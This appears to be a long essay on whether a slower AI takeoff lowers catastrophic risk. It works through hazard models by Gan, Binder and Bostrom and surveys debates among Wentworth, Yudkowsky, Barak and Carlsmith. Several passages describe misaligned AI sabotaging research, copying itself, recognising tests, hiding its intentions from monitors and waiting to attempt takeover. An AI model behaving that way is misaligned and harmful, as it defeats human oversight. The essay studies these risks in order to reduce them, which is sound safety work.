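Gan divides the danger into two kinds, following Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. State hazard accrues with each month spent at a given capability level. For example, each day a company runs a capable but misaligned AI, the AI has another chance to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage research. Step hazard accrues with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, because it comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows.

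If a takeoff takes twice as long to cover the same range of capability, the total state hazard doubles and the total step hazard stays the same. Without safety research, a slower takeoff is therefore at best as safe as a faster one, and any benefit has to come from what people do with the extra time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the same accounting to argue for faster technological progress in general. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, so it lowers the total hazard, provided the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Catastrophe is also certain eventually if progress stops completely, because the hazard then stays constant, and even a small constant hazard accumulates without limit.

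Step hazard, which they call transition risk, complicates this result. In their model, the monthly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If progress is twice as fast, it takes half as many months to reach a given level. When ζ is 1, the monthly hazard doubles, so the total over those months is unchanged. When ζ is 2, the monthly hazard quadruples and the total doubles. When ζ is below 1, the total falls. Step hazard is usually defined as danger that doesn't depend on how long a gain takes, which is the case where ζ is 1. Someone who thinks hasty training runs are more dangerous than careful ones is in effect choosing a ζ above 1, and then a longer takeoff lowers the risk even if nobody does safety research.

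Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Technology makes the world more dangerous as it advances, while safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. Suppose the safety measures multiply the hazard by (1 + t)^(−2) after t years. If technology multiplies the hazard by (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative hazard over all future time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

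Much of the alignment research done by people takes calendar time, like the safety measures in that example. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. That is reasonable for technology as a whole, where growth also brings vaccines and the wealth to pay for safety. It applies to an AI takeoff only if alignment research speeds up along with everything else.

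### A takeoff at constant speed

A simplified example shows how these quantities combine. Suppose capability rises at a constant speed over a takeoff of T months. State hazard is a constant h per month. Step hazard adds up to K over the whole takeoff, so it contributes K/T each month. Safety research begins when the takeoff does, and every month of it lowers all later hazard by the same proportion, which the safety yield, σ (sigma), determines. At month t the hazard is (h + K/T) × e^(−σt), and adding this up over the takeoff gives

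H = (h + K/T) × (1 − e^(−σT)) / σ

When safety research achieves nothing, σ is zero and the formula reduces to H = hT + K. The table compares takeoffs of 18 and 36 months under five sets of assumptions. In the first four rows K is ln 4, which means step hazard alone would give a 75% chance of catastrophe without safety research. A yield of 0.086, the value Gan uses, removes about 8% of all later hazard each month.

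| Safety yield per month (σ) | State hazard per month (h) | Total step hazard (K) | Risk over 18 months | Risk over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.086 | 0 | ln 4 | 51% | 35% |
| 0.086 | 0.01 | ln 4 | 55% | 42% |
| 0 | 0 | ln 4 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 0.01 | ln 4 | 79% | 83% |
| 0.086 | 0.077 | 0 | 51% | 57% |

The first row is the case people who fear a fast takeoff have in mind. All the danger comes from capability gains, and in the longer takeoff more of those gains happen after researchers have learned something. Even so, doubling the time removes less than a third of the risk. In the third row researchers learn nothing, and duration makes no difference. In the fourth they learn nothing and the AI already in use is also dangerous, so the longer takeoff is worse.

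The last row has the same safety yield as the first and the same 51% risk over 18 months, but all of its danger is state hazard. In this case, doubling the length raises the risk to 57%. Safety research makes each month less dangerous than the one before, but the extra 18 months still add some risk. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the length of the takeoff, its risk and the productivity of safety research, and still disagree about whether a longer takeoff would be safer.

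With K at ln 4 and a state hazard of 1% a month, doubling the takeoff from 18 to 36 months lowers the risk if the safety yield is above about 0.013, less than a sixth of Gan's value. With Gan's yield, the same doubling lowers the risk as long as the state hazard is below about 0.14 a month. Extra time therefore helps across a wide range of values, but these thresholds apply only to this example, in which the dangers are constant and knowledge never goes out of date. In more realistic models, the safety yield and the mix of state and step hazard still determine how much duration matters and whether extra time helps or hurts.

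### Gan's takeoff model

Gan drops the assumptions of constant speed and constant danger. The model covers the period from the Automated Coder to Top-expert-dominating AI, and its central equation is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ (lambda) | The hazard at a given moment |
| F | Capability, from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at Top-expert-dominating AI |
| dF/dt | The speed of progress, or capability gained per month |
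| h(F) | State hazard per month of running AI at capability F, before any safety knowledge |
| k(F) | Step hazard per unit of capability gained at F, before any safety knowledge |
| S | The stock of safety knowledge, which starts at zero |
| e^(−S) | The share of the hazard that remains once researchers have that knowledge |

Inside the brackets, Gan adds the danger of running the current AI to the danger of moving to a stronger one. Multiplying by e^(−S) scales both down, so half the hazard remains when S is 0.69 and a quarter remains when S is 1.39. Adding up λ over the takeoff gives H, which the earlier formula converts into a probability.

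Speed depends on compute and on how good the AI already is at research. Gan assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months, that research goes twice as fast with four times the compute, and that the AI at the end of the takeoff does research ten times as fast as the AI at the start when both have the same compute. At what Gan calls full speed, a company spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, halving the share of compute for capability research stretches an 18-month takeoff to only about 22 months, because compute keeps growing.

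If a company uses the usual 5% of its compute for safety, its safety knowledge grows each month by the safety yield. Half of this growth needs no dedicated compute, since the company learns from studying the AI it has already deployed. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns. If the company put all its compute into safety research, it would use twenty times as much as usual but learn only about 2.7 times as fast.

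Gan chose these relationships for illustration and writes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. Probably nobody can measure it directly, because researchers can count the faults they fix but can't observe how many catastrophes they prevented. Evidence about how quickly people find and correct misalignment today is relevant, but turning it into a yield would still require judging which of those faults could have led to a loss of control.

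Two other assumptions affect how the model's probabilities can be used. The first is that knowledge gained from weaker systems protects people equally well from stronger ones. Gan tests this by letting half the knowledge go out of date during the takeoff. A year's pause at the start, with capability research compute moved into safety, then lowers the risk by 44 percentage points instead of 60. The second is that the danger ends when Top-expert-dominating AI arrives, for example because AI that people still control can help align its successors. If AI remains dangerous after that, the probability for the takeoff leaves out part of the total risk.

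### Where the 75% comes from

Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals published in August 2026. In the example, the takeoff from Automated Coder to Top-expert-dominating AI lasts a year and a half at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Under a safety-case regime, outside assessors would estimate the risk each company is running and the government would cap it. The example supposes that such a regime could reduce the chance of takeover to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, the government would allow each an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

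These numbers are illustrative judgments, not estimates. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, and offers the figures "for the sake of example". Gan likewise presents the results as implications of those judgments.

The figures in the example are at least consistent with each other. A 40% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which three companies would reach in about 17 months at 1% a month each. If the regime stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the average hazard per company would have to be about 0.6% a month to keep the probability at 40%.

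Gan set the overall level of hazard so that a full-speed takeoff would give a 75% probability of catastrophe. To set the safety yield, Gan treated the safety-case regime as a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual rate and compute held constant. After the pause, capability follows the same path it would have followed without one. The safety yield is then how productive safety research has to be for the pause to lower the risk from 75% to 40%.

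The yield comes out to 0.086 a month. At that rate, a year of research reduces all later hazard to 36% of what it would have been, so H falls from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds 0.02 because the company is still running a slightly dangerous AI. The total is 0.51, which gives a 40% probability of catastrophe.

The yield thus restates the AI Futures Project's two probabilities, combined with Gan's reading of the regime as a pause. That reading probably overstates the effect of delay. The proposals favour safety cases partly because they encourage companies to take measures other than slowing down, such as withdrawing a model caught misbehaving, choosing safer but less efficient designs, and paying for closer monitoring. If such measures account for some of the fall from 75% to 40%, a year of delay alone would achieve less, and the true yield in this scenario would be lower than 0.086.

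The mix of hazards is also an assumption. Gan splits the full-speed hazard equally between state and step, and places three quarters of it in the upper half of the capability range, which the takeoff crosses in its last three months. By the end of the takeoff, the hazard is 1.2 per month. It can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability. If it stayed at that level for a month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 70%.

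In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the user supplies the probability of catastrophe for a full-speed takeoff, so it can't be calculated from the takeoff's duration alone. The paper's 36-month and nine-month variants both have a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed because Gan adjusted the hazard to produce that figure. The same equations would also work with 40% for the slow takeoff and 90% for the fast one.

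Gan also reports results for a full-speed risk of 25%, the chance that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers find medians of 5% to 10%. These figures cover different events and periods, so they aren't directly comparable to the 75%. But they show how much the starting point depends on whose estimate is used, even with the takeoff fixed at 18 months.

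The model is more useful for estimating what happens if people slow down a given takeoff. The hazard at each capability level then stays the same, and changing the duration does change the calculated risk. Forecasters easily confuse this with comparing a world where AI naturally develops fast to one where it naturally develops slowly. Those worlds may differ in how dangerous their AI systems are, and if they do, we can learn little about the difference between them from the effect of deliberately slowing one down.

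### The same duration with different risks

Even for a given takeoff, duration is a poor guide to Gan's probabilities. The takeoffs in the following table all last 30 months, a year longer than at full speed. They have the same AI systems, the same safety yield and the same full-speed risk of 75%, but they differ in how the company uses the extra year and its compute.

| How the company lengthens the takeoff to 30 months | Risk of catastrophe |
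|---|---|
| Cuts capability research from 50% of compute to 7.7% and keeps safety research at 5% | 47% |
| Pauses for a year at the start, with safety research at 5% and no growth in compute | 40% |
| Pauses for a year at the start and moves the compute for capability research into safety | 15% |
| Puts all its compute into safety for a year, then everything that capability research doesn't need | 2% |

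The last row is more of a limiting case than a plan, because customers get no compute until the takeoff is over. The rows also differ in when the extra time comes, which matters because the danger varies so much over the takeoff. But the second and third rows have pauses of the same length at the same point, so the gap between them comes from using more compute for safety during the pause.

A company can also reduce the risk without lengthening the takeoff. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a company that moves compute from its customers to safety research, especially early on, and leaves capability research alone. Every capability arrives on the same date as before, and the takeoff still lasts 18 months. The risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the more optimistic case. A forecast based only on duration would miss this reduction.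 Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of the services they would have received during the takeoff.

The safety yield, which nobody has measured, matters just as much. If everything else stays the same, an eighteen-month takeoff has an 86% chance of catastrophe when the yield is three quarters of Gan's value and a 32% chance when it is twice Gan's value. That difference is larger than most people would expect from adding a year to the takeoff.

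If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the chance of catastrophe. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of compute and sets safety research at 25%. The resulting takeoff lasts 30 months, like those in the table, but with a yield of zero the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The increase is small because half the hazard is step hazard, which the slower pace doesn't affect.

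A year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it. The company's compute keeps growing during the pause, so when work resumes, the company passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster and spends less time exposed to their state hazard. That lowers cumulative hazard by 0.20, while the wait adds only 0.03. The result depends on step hazard being strictly proportional to speed. If rushing makes each gain more dangerous, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model when ζ is above 1, the faster progress after the pause could cancel or reverse the benefit.

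### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's model also gives a condition for when a short delay lowers the risk. Suppose a company stops advancing for one month and then continues exactly as it would have. The delay lowers cumulative hazard by approximately

v = mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of running the current AI for a month while waiting. New knowledge removes a fraction m of everything still to come, and the price is one more month of state hazard. The delay is worthwhile if v is positive.

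At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002, so a month of delay lowers H by about 0.117. Since the chance of survival is one in four, this cuts the 75% risk by roughly 3 percentage points. If the company moves its capability research compute into safety during the delay, it learns about twice as fast, and the month lowers H by 0.255 instead. From month 15.9 of the eighteen-month takeoff, a delay at the usual level of safety research raises the risk, because the AI in use is by then very dangerous to keep running and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

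When m is zero, v is negative at every point in the takeoff, so this kind of delay only adds risk. In Gan's scenario it adds very little risk early on, because w is so small. A sceptic about safety research could reasonably accept an early delay in case the research worked.

Gan traces this comparison between added safety and added exposure to Damon Binder's 2021 model of when to launch a superintelligent system. Binder's model has no takeoff. A developer launches the system once. If it is aligned, humanity is safe from then on, and if it is misaligned, humanity goes extinct. Waiting gives researchers time to make alignment more likely, but it also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other threats that an aligned superintelligence could have prevented, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

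The chance of a good outcome is the probability of surviving until launch multiplied by the probability, p, that the system is then aligned. Waiting raises this chance as long as the annual percentage growth in p is greater than the annual background risk of extinction. For example, if another year of research would raise p from 50% to 52%, p would grow by 4%, and waiting would be worthwhile if the background risk were below about 4% a year.

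The condition has the same form as Gan's, but the risk of waiting has a different source. In Binder's model it comes from everything except the system under development, and is low by most estimates. In Gan's model it comes from the AI that companies are already running, so it rises as the takeoff proceeds. Binder's condition therefore fits a decision to hold back a finished system, if keeping it switched off is safe. It fits a takeoff less well, because companies would be using increasingly capable AI throughout.

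Suppose the background risk is 1% a year and a system launched today would have a 75% chance of being misaligned. If research reduces that chance at a continuous rate of 0.2% a year, the developer should launch immediately, because waiting adds more risk than it removes. At 10% a year, the best wait is about 21 years, by which time the chance of misalignment has fallen to 9%. At 100% a year, the best wait is a little over four years, by which time the chance has fallen to 1%.

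Bostrom reached a similar result in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, which weighs the interests of people alive today. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, he found that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour launching soon, and only moderate rates justify a long delay. The length of the best delay is therefore a poor measure of how hard alignment is, since a short delay could mean that safety research is working very well or hardly at all.

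## What follows if alignment difficulty does not depend on speed?

In Gan's and Binder's models, extra time is valuable because safety research lowers the danger at some rate. Some writers doubt that time has much value, saying that the difficulty of alignment doesn't depend on how fast AI develops. That claim can mean three things, each with different consequences for inferring risk from takeoff duration.

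The claim that alignment difficulty does not depend on speed can mean that alignment takes the same amount of work in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. On this reading, the inference from a longer takeoff to lower risk still holds, because researchers have more time to do the same work.

It can also mean that researchers can get the necessary knowledge only from the final systems, the ones that could take over if they tried. On this reading, researchers could spend ten years on weaker AI and still lack most of what they need. The important period is the time between the arrival of those final systems and the point of no return, which could be a few weeks however long the takeoff lasts.

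The claim that alignment difficulty does not depend on speed can also mean that the outcome depends on how AI systems turn out by default. Ordinary training might produce trustworthy systems without special effort, or it might produce systems that no realistic effort could fix. In either case, takeoff duration does not affect whether alignment succeeds.

### What doubling the time is worth

Suppose alignment requires somewhere between 1 and 10,000 units of research, and a forecaster has no idea where in that range the answer lies. One way to express this is a log-uniform distribution, which gives each tenfold step (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) the same probability, here 25%. Suppose also that the research done, W, is proportional to the takeoff's duration, and that alignment succeeds if W is at least as large as the difficulty. For any W in the range,

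P(success) = log₁₀(W) / 4

If an 18-month takeoff produces 100 units of research, the chance of success is 50%. A 36-month takeoff produces 200 units, and the chance is 57.5%. Each further doubling adds 7.5 percentage points, until the total reaches 10,000 units. Raising the chance from 50% to 75% would take ten times as much research, which at this rate means a 15-year takeoff.

The gain depends heavily on the range the forecaster starts with.

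| Range of possible difficulty | Success with 100 units | Success with 200 units | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 50% | 57.5% | 7.5 points |
| 50 to 500 | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| 1 to 10 | 100% | 100% | None |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0% | 0% | None |

Someone confident that the problem is roughly the size of the available effort should care four times as much about duration as someone who has no idea how large it is. In the last two rows, duration doesn't matter, although difficulty is still a fixed amount of work. The default-outcome reading can therefore be true simply because the problem is far too easy or far too hard for another year or two to make a difference.

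Assuming that work is proportional to duration could overstate or understate the gain from a longer takeoff. If researchers did half of the 100 units before takeoff began, doubling the takeoff gives them 150 units instead of 200, and the gain in the first row falls to 4.4 points. If the number of researchers doubles every year, they do five times as much work in a four-year takeoff as in a two-year one, and the gain rises to 17.5 points.

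*How Hard a Problem Is Alignment?* (2026) tries to estimate the range of possible difficulty. It starts with a scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic, on which alignment might be trivial, as hard as the steam engine, the Apollo programme or P versus NP (a famous problem in theoretical computer science), or impossible. The post estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and that rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. By early 2026, people had put between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years into AI safety, and the post's rough guess is that the job was 10% to 20% done.

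These figures are very rough, and most come from asking AI chatbots for order-of-magnitude estimates. But if alignment lies somewhere between steam-engine safety and Apollo on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the total work adds about 13 to 15 points. P versus NP is different. So few people can make progress on it that, by the same estimates, mathematicians have spent only about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on it in 55 years. According to the post, alignment is more likely to resemble air or nuclear safety, where people add precautions until the result is safe enough, than to depend on the kind of idea that P versus NP needs.

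### Faults that experience does not reveal

In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, Wentworth (2022) uses the example of an air conditioner to argue against relying on extra time. The portable unit was the top-rated new one on Amazon, with 4.7 stars out of 5. Its single hose blows hot air out of the window, and outdoor air, which is also hot on a hot day, leaks into the house to replace it. Customers are satisfied because the space in front of the machine is pleasantly cool. Only four of 104 reviews gave one star, and Wentworth found none that mentioned the leak.

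Wentworth argues that people fix only the faults they notice, and that "problems do not automatically become obvious over time." Developers will remove an AI's visible faults at almost any takeoff speed, because those are easy to fix. The rest will survive a slow takeoff as well as a fast one. Worse, if developers train AI on human judgments of what is good, they select for whatever looks good to people, including things people misjudge. Wentworth concludes that alignment isn't importantly easier in a slow takeoff, at least not because of the opportunity for trial and error.

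Paul Christiano agreed that people can paper over alignment problems even when they have a long time, but he thought the air conditioner example was weak. He estimated that using one hose reduced efficiency by 25% to 30%, but that customers overestimated the unit's value by only about 10%. A cheaper machine that was easier to set up could be a sensible choice for many of them.

Wentworth then tested an air conditioner with and without a second hose made of cardboard, and reported the results in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*. He had predicted that the second hose would increase the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature by at least 50%, and probably by about 100%. It increased the difference by 10% with the fan on low and 19% with the fan on high, less than either he or Christiano had predicted. But the room stayed fairly cool even with the air conditioner off. Compared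 with that baseline, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F on the high setting and two hoses cooled it by 5.1°F, so the second hose roughly doubled the effect. Wentworth preferred this analysis but warned that he hadn't planned it in advance and that readers should be suspicious of it.

The air conditioner example probably does involve a real fault that most buyers missed, but it is weak evidence about AI safety because alignment researchers, unlike those buyers, are looking for hidden faults. The US Department of Energy knew about the leak and included it in the official efficiency rating, but gave 80% of the weight to a test in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the indoor air, so the leak hardly affected the score. Noticing the fault was not enough to get it fixed, which is a problem for optimists about slow takeoff as well as for Wentworth's explanation.

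In the comments on the post, one reader objected that some faults take months or years to find, so a community actively searching for them will find more in a longer takeoff. Wentworth replied with a toy model. Suppose a group can find 80% of a system's problems but will never find the other 20%, because it won't occur to anyone to ask the right questions. The group finds half of the findable problems in the first week, another quarter in the next two weeks, another eighth in the next four, and so on. After a bit over two years it has found 79.5% of all the problems, and further time adds almost nothing.

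The reader answered that the case for a longer takeoff needs only some probability that every fatal fault is findable. Wentworth thought it would be a miracle if every one were findable. The reader's logic is right, because even a small chance that time helps gives time some value. But a forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that trial and error can find every fatal fault can't expect more than a 30% chance of success by that route, even with unlimited time.

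Wentworth's model also depends on how quickly the group works. Suppose the group has an 80% chance of ever finding a particular fatal fault. At the pace in the model, the chance of having found it is 79% after 18 months and 79.5% after 36, so doubling the takeoff adds half a percentage point. If the first half of the findable problems took a year instead of a week, with the same pattern afterwards, the chance would be 48% after 18 months and 60% after 36, so doubling would add 12 points. A fifth of the problems are unfindable in both versions, which limits the chance to 80%. Whether duration matters below that limit depends on how long the findable problems take to find, and current research on finding faults gives some evidence about that.

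Later in the exchange, Wentworth narrowed the claim. The value of time levels off quickly for finding problems by trial and error, but time still helps researchers build mathematical tools for looking inside AI systems. These tools could reveal problems that no test would. Researchers don't need near-human AI to build them, so a year before takeoff would be worth about as much for this work as a year during it. A forecaster who accepted this view would care about the total time available rather than how much of it came during takeoff.

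Wentworth didn't expect AI assistance to change this. He thought that by the time AI could greatly speed up the hard parts of alignment, it could do the same for AI research in general, and capabilities would already be running away. The reader pointed out that an AI able to do half of both kinds of research would help before then, although it would also make the runaway start sooner. A leading company could also choose to use its AI for alignment first, and it would have more opportunity to do so in a long takeoff than in a short one.

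In a follow-up, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth describes other ways trial and error can break down. Programmers who are paid to reduce the number of error messages may write software that fails silently. People may also never ask an important question, such as whether a cheap garage fusion generator designed by an AI could easily be turned into a bomb. Slower development does not remove either problem.

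Leaded petrol, another of the post's examples, is less favourable to the claim that speed is irrelevant. Laboratory tests didn't reveal the harm because it took decades to appear, but a long enough trial would have exposed it. If some AI faults are like this, a longer takeoff would help, though perhaps only if it lasted for many years.

The follow-up is also mainly advice about what to work on. If trial and error is enough to align AI, people will probably survive, so Wentworth wants safety researchers to focus on the cases where it isn't. That can be good advice even if those cases are unlikely. A forecaster has to estimate how likely they are, but Wentworth's examples show only that trial and error sometimes fails.

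### The first test with everything at stake

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even a slow approach to superintelligence ends in a test that people can't repeat. They explain why in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period in which AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. "After" begins when it could succeed if it tried. Developers have to align AI Before, and the alignment has to hold After, in conditions they could not test.

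Their analogy is a co-worker, Bob, whom somebody wants to make dictator of the country. Making him mock dictator of a town first is a poor test, because the townspeople are watching and can still remove him. Developers could similarly try to fool an AI into believing that it has a chance to seize power. But an AI that they can fool differs from one that can find a real opportunity and understand it in detail. Any conclusion developers draw about the more capable AI from testing the one they fooled depends on an untested theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable.

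Yudkowsky connected this to takeoff speed in a comment on a review of the book: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." This is a version of the late-knowledge reading, in which researchers could have twenty years of Before and still lack the observation that matters most.

Clara Collier disagreed in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, arguing that people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it's fairly fast. Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that people might get years of useful experience with weaker AI, which makes going slowly broadly helpful, but that they'd be learning from failures at easier goals. If a weak AI tries to take over and fails, its developers learn something, but they still have no experience of an AI strong enough to succeed. Harms compares this to having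 one chance to deflect an asteroid, where earlier work on spacecraft is relevant but doesn't provide a second chance.

Having only one attempt makes failure irreversible, but preparation can still improve the odds that the attempt succeeds. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that engineers occasionally succeed on the first try when they have robust tools and strong predictive theories. More time could help people develop both.

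The log-uniform example can include this problem. Let q be the probability that methods which work on the last safe systems also work on the first dangerous ones. The chance of success is q multiplied by the chance that researchers have done enough work. Doubling the takeoff raises the chance of success from 25% to 28.75% if q is 50%, and from 5% to 5.75% if q is 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares think q is very low for any foreseeable method. If so, most of the risk would remain even if the takeoff were long enough to complete all the work.

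An argument that q is low has to identify differences between the two situations that would make the methods fail. Not every difference would, and one commenter observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares think the crucial difference is that an AI that can win has a reason to act that a weaker AI lacks.

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the alignment researcher Boaz Barak says he thinks the book implicitly assumes a sharp threshold between AI that isn't superintelligent and AI that is. He instead expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with more responsible work. People would get no warning along the way only if misaligned models hid their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks, which Barak finds very unlikely. If people do lose control, he expects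 them to have "had many shots and missed them all."

A commenter replied that developers could correct every failure they saw and still be surprised by a takeover attempt, because an AI might avoid thinking about takeover while it has no chance of winning. The first full test of the developers' monitoring would then be on an AI that could win, and they couldn't fix the monitoring and try again. Another commenter suggested that developers might get at least some warning, because an AI with a 10% chance of success might try anyway if it expected more powerful systems to replace it soon.

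Barak's argument gives good reason to expect many visible failures in a gradual takeoff, but it is less convincing about the failure that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Capability can rise smoothly while behaviour changes suddenly, if an AI begins to act only when its chance of success passes a certain level. However, early systems might misjudge whether they had reached that level.

In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that she should have distinguished more carefully between an intelligence explosion and other kinds of rapid progress. She still thought the book's scenario required a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems. This dispute is mostly about the size of that final jump. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a similar point more hopefully. If developers use each generation of AI to make the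 next one safe, small steps help even when takeoff is fairly fast. A long takeoff that ends in a large jump could have a lower q than a short one without jumps.

### Good behaviour in a slow takeoff

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* explains how such a change in behaviour could arise. As AI becomes more capable, it gets better at predicting what its overseers want to see and which attempts to gain power they would catch. Visible misbehaviour could therefore become rarer even if the AI is no better aligned. People might then conclude that they had solved the problem, or that the early incidents had come from a lack of intelligence. Carlsmith compares them to parents, who easily see through a small child's lies but aren't prepared by that to detect the lies of an adult much cleverer than they are.

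In a footnote he adds that the period of open misbehaviour could be short or absent even when capabilities grow gradually. An AI that understands why power is useful may soon understand how to avoid getting caught, since the two kinds of understanding are similar.

If alignment difficulty does not depend on speed, that affects how much a long quiet period should reassure people. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and a misaligned one has a 60% chance of being caught in a year of testing. After one clean year, the probability that it is aligned rises from 50% to 71%. If a second year is an independent test, another clean result raises it to 86%. But if the AI got through the first year because it can recognise tests, it will probably get through the second the same way, and the figure should stay close to 71%. A longer takeoff allows more months of good behaviour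 in both cases, but those months add much evidence only if they include new kinds of test.

Carlsmith argues that serious risk doesn't require a fast takeoff, discontinuous progress, one group with a large lead, an intelligence explosion, or a single AI that repeatedly improves itself. In 2021, based on an argument that assumes none of these conditions, he estimated about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

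Some of the danger Carlsmith describes comes from people who know about the problem and carry on. Cautious developers might agree that certain systems sometimes seek power, while less cautious ones use them anyway for profit or military advantage, which pressures everyone else to follow. He finds climate change a sobering comparison. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions were still a problem decades later. He acknowledges that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace, which could prompt a quicker response.

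This is a good reason not to treat a slow takeoff as safe, but it is not a good reason to doubt that a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one. Carlsmith himself says speed can make an important difference. His position is compatible with the fixed-work reading, on which a longer takeoff lowers the risk but could still leave it far too high.

### Speed when alignment is easy

If alignment succeeds, a fast takeoff might even be an advantage. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) defines a hard takeoff as a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Sarma points out that takeoff speed describes how fast the AI's intelligence grows, not how fast the world changes, though people often imagine a hard takeoff as an explosion that throws society into chaos. An AI with the right values would act with more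 knowledge and skill the more intelligent it was, so it could introduce changes more carefully. The sooner it became superintelligent, the less disruptive the transition would therefore be.

The conclusion is plausible if the designers have got the AI's values right and those values remain stable as it improves. But that condition leaves the risk of misalignment out of the comparison. Sarma accepts that a soft takeoff, lasting months or years, may give people a chance to intervene if the first systems have design flaws. If the values are 90% likely to be right, a hard takeoff might bring a smoother transition nine times in ten and remove that chance to intervene the tenth time. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much smoother the transition would be, which Sarma doesn't estimate in the note.

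Manheim (2022), in *AI Governance across Slow/Fast Takeoff and Easy/Hard Alignment spectra*, treats speed and difficulty as separate dimensions and distinguishes three levels of difficulty. Under alignment by default, ordinary training gives AI goals close enough to human values. Under prosaic alignment, the problem is somewhat hard but developers can solve it with methods within reach. Under provable alignment, only AI with a kind of mathematical guarantee that nobody can yet provide would be safe. Manheim asks what governance, meaning the norms, institutions and policies that shape AI development, could achieve in each case.

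| Alignment difficulty | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| By default | Help people and AIs cooperate under agreed rules, until AI replaces or improves human institutions | Governance soon becomes irrelevant, because AI takes over the task |
| Prosaic | Make sure that every early AGI goes through robust alignment procedures | Have the standards, monitoring and safety norms in place before AGI exists |
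| Provable | Try to prevent misaligned systems by policing AI work as it continues | Act before takeoff, for example with intensive monitoring or limits on compute |

In the top row, alignment succeeds at either speed. The middle row is closest to the fixed-work reading, since more time lets more developers learn the methods and apply them. In the bottom row, a slow takeoff may not bring anyone closer to a mathematical guarantee, but it gives governments some chance of stopping people from building dangerous systems. A longer takeoff can therefore lower alignment risk even if it doesn't help anyone solve alignment. A forecaster who is sure that more research would be useless still has to consider whether more time would help people refrain from building such systems.

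People often confuse the two dimensions of the grid because higher speed and greater difficulty both shift the useful governance work to the years before AGI, so a planner may respond to them in much the same way. The distinction matters to a forecaster, because a fast takeoff with easy alignment could turn out well, while a slow one with very hard alignment could end in catastrophe. A commenter objected that speed and difficulty are probably correlated, and Manheim replied that they are still conceptually distinct.

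### How long it is worth waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses a basic model much like Binder's to find the best launch date at different rates of safety progress. The models differ mainly in the harm from waiting, which in Bostrom's is that people keep dying of ordinary causes. In his model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, or 1,400 if a launch succeeds and improves medicine.

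These assumptions imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If r is zero, the threshold is 97%, so people should launch immediately unless catastrophe is almost certain. As r rises, the threshold falls, because each year of waiting achieves more.

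*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the best delays for a range of starting risks. The delays for a starting risk of 80% are shown below, along with the risk remaining at launch under the model's assumptions.

| Annual reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
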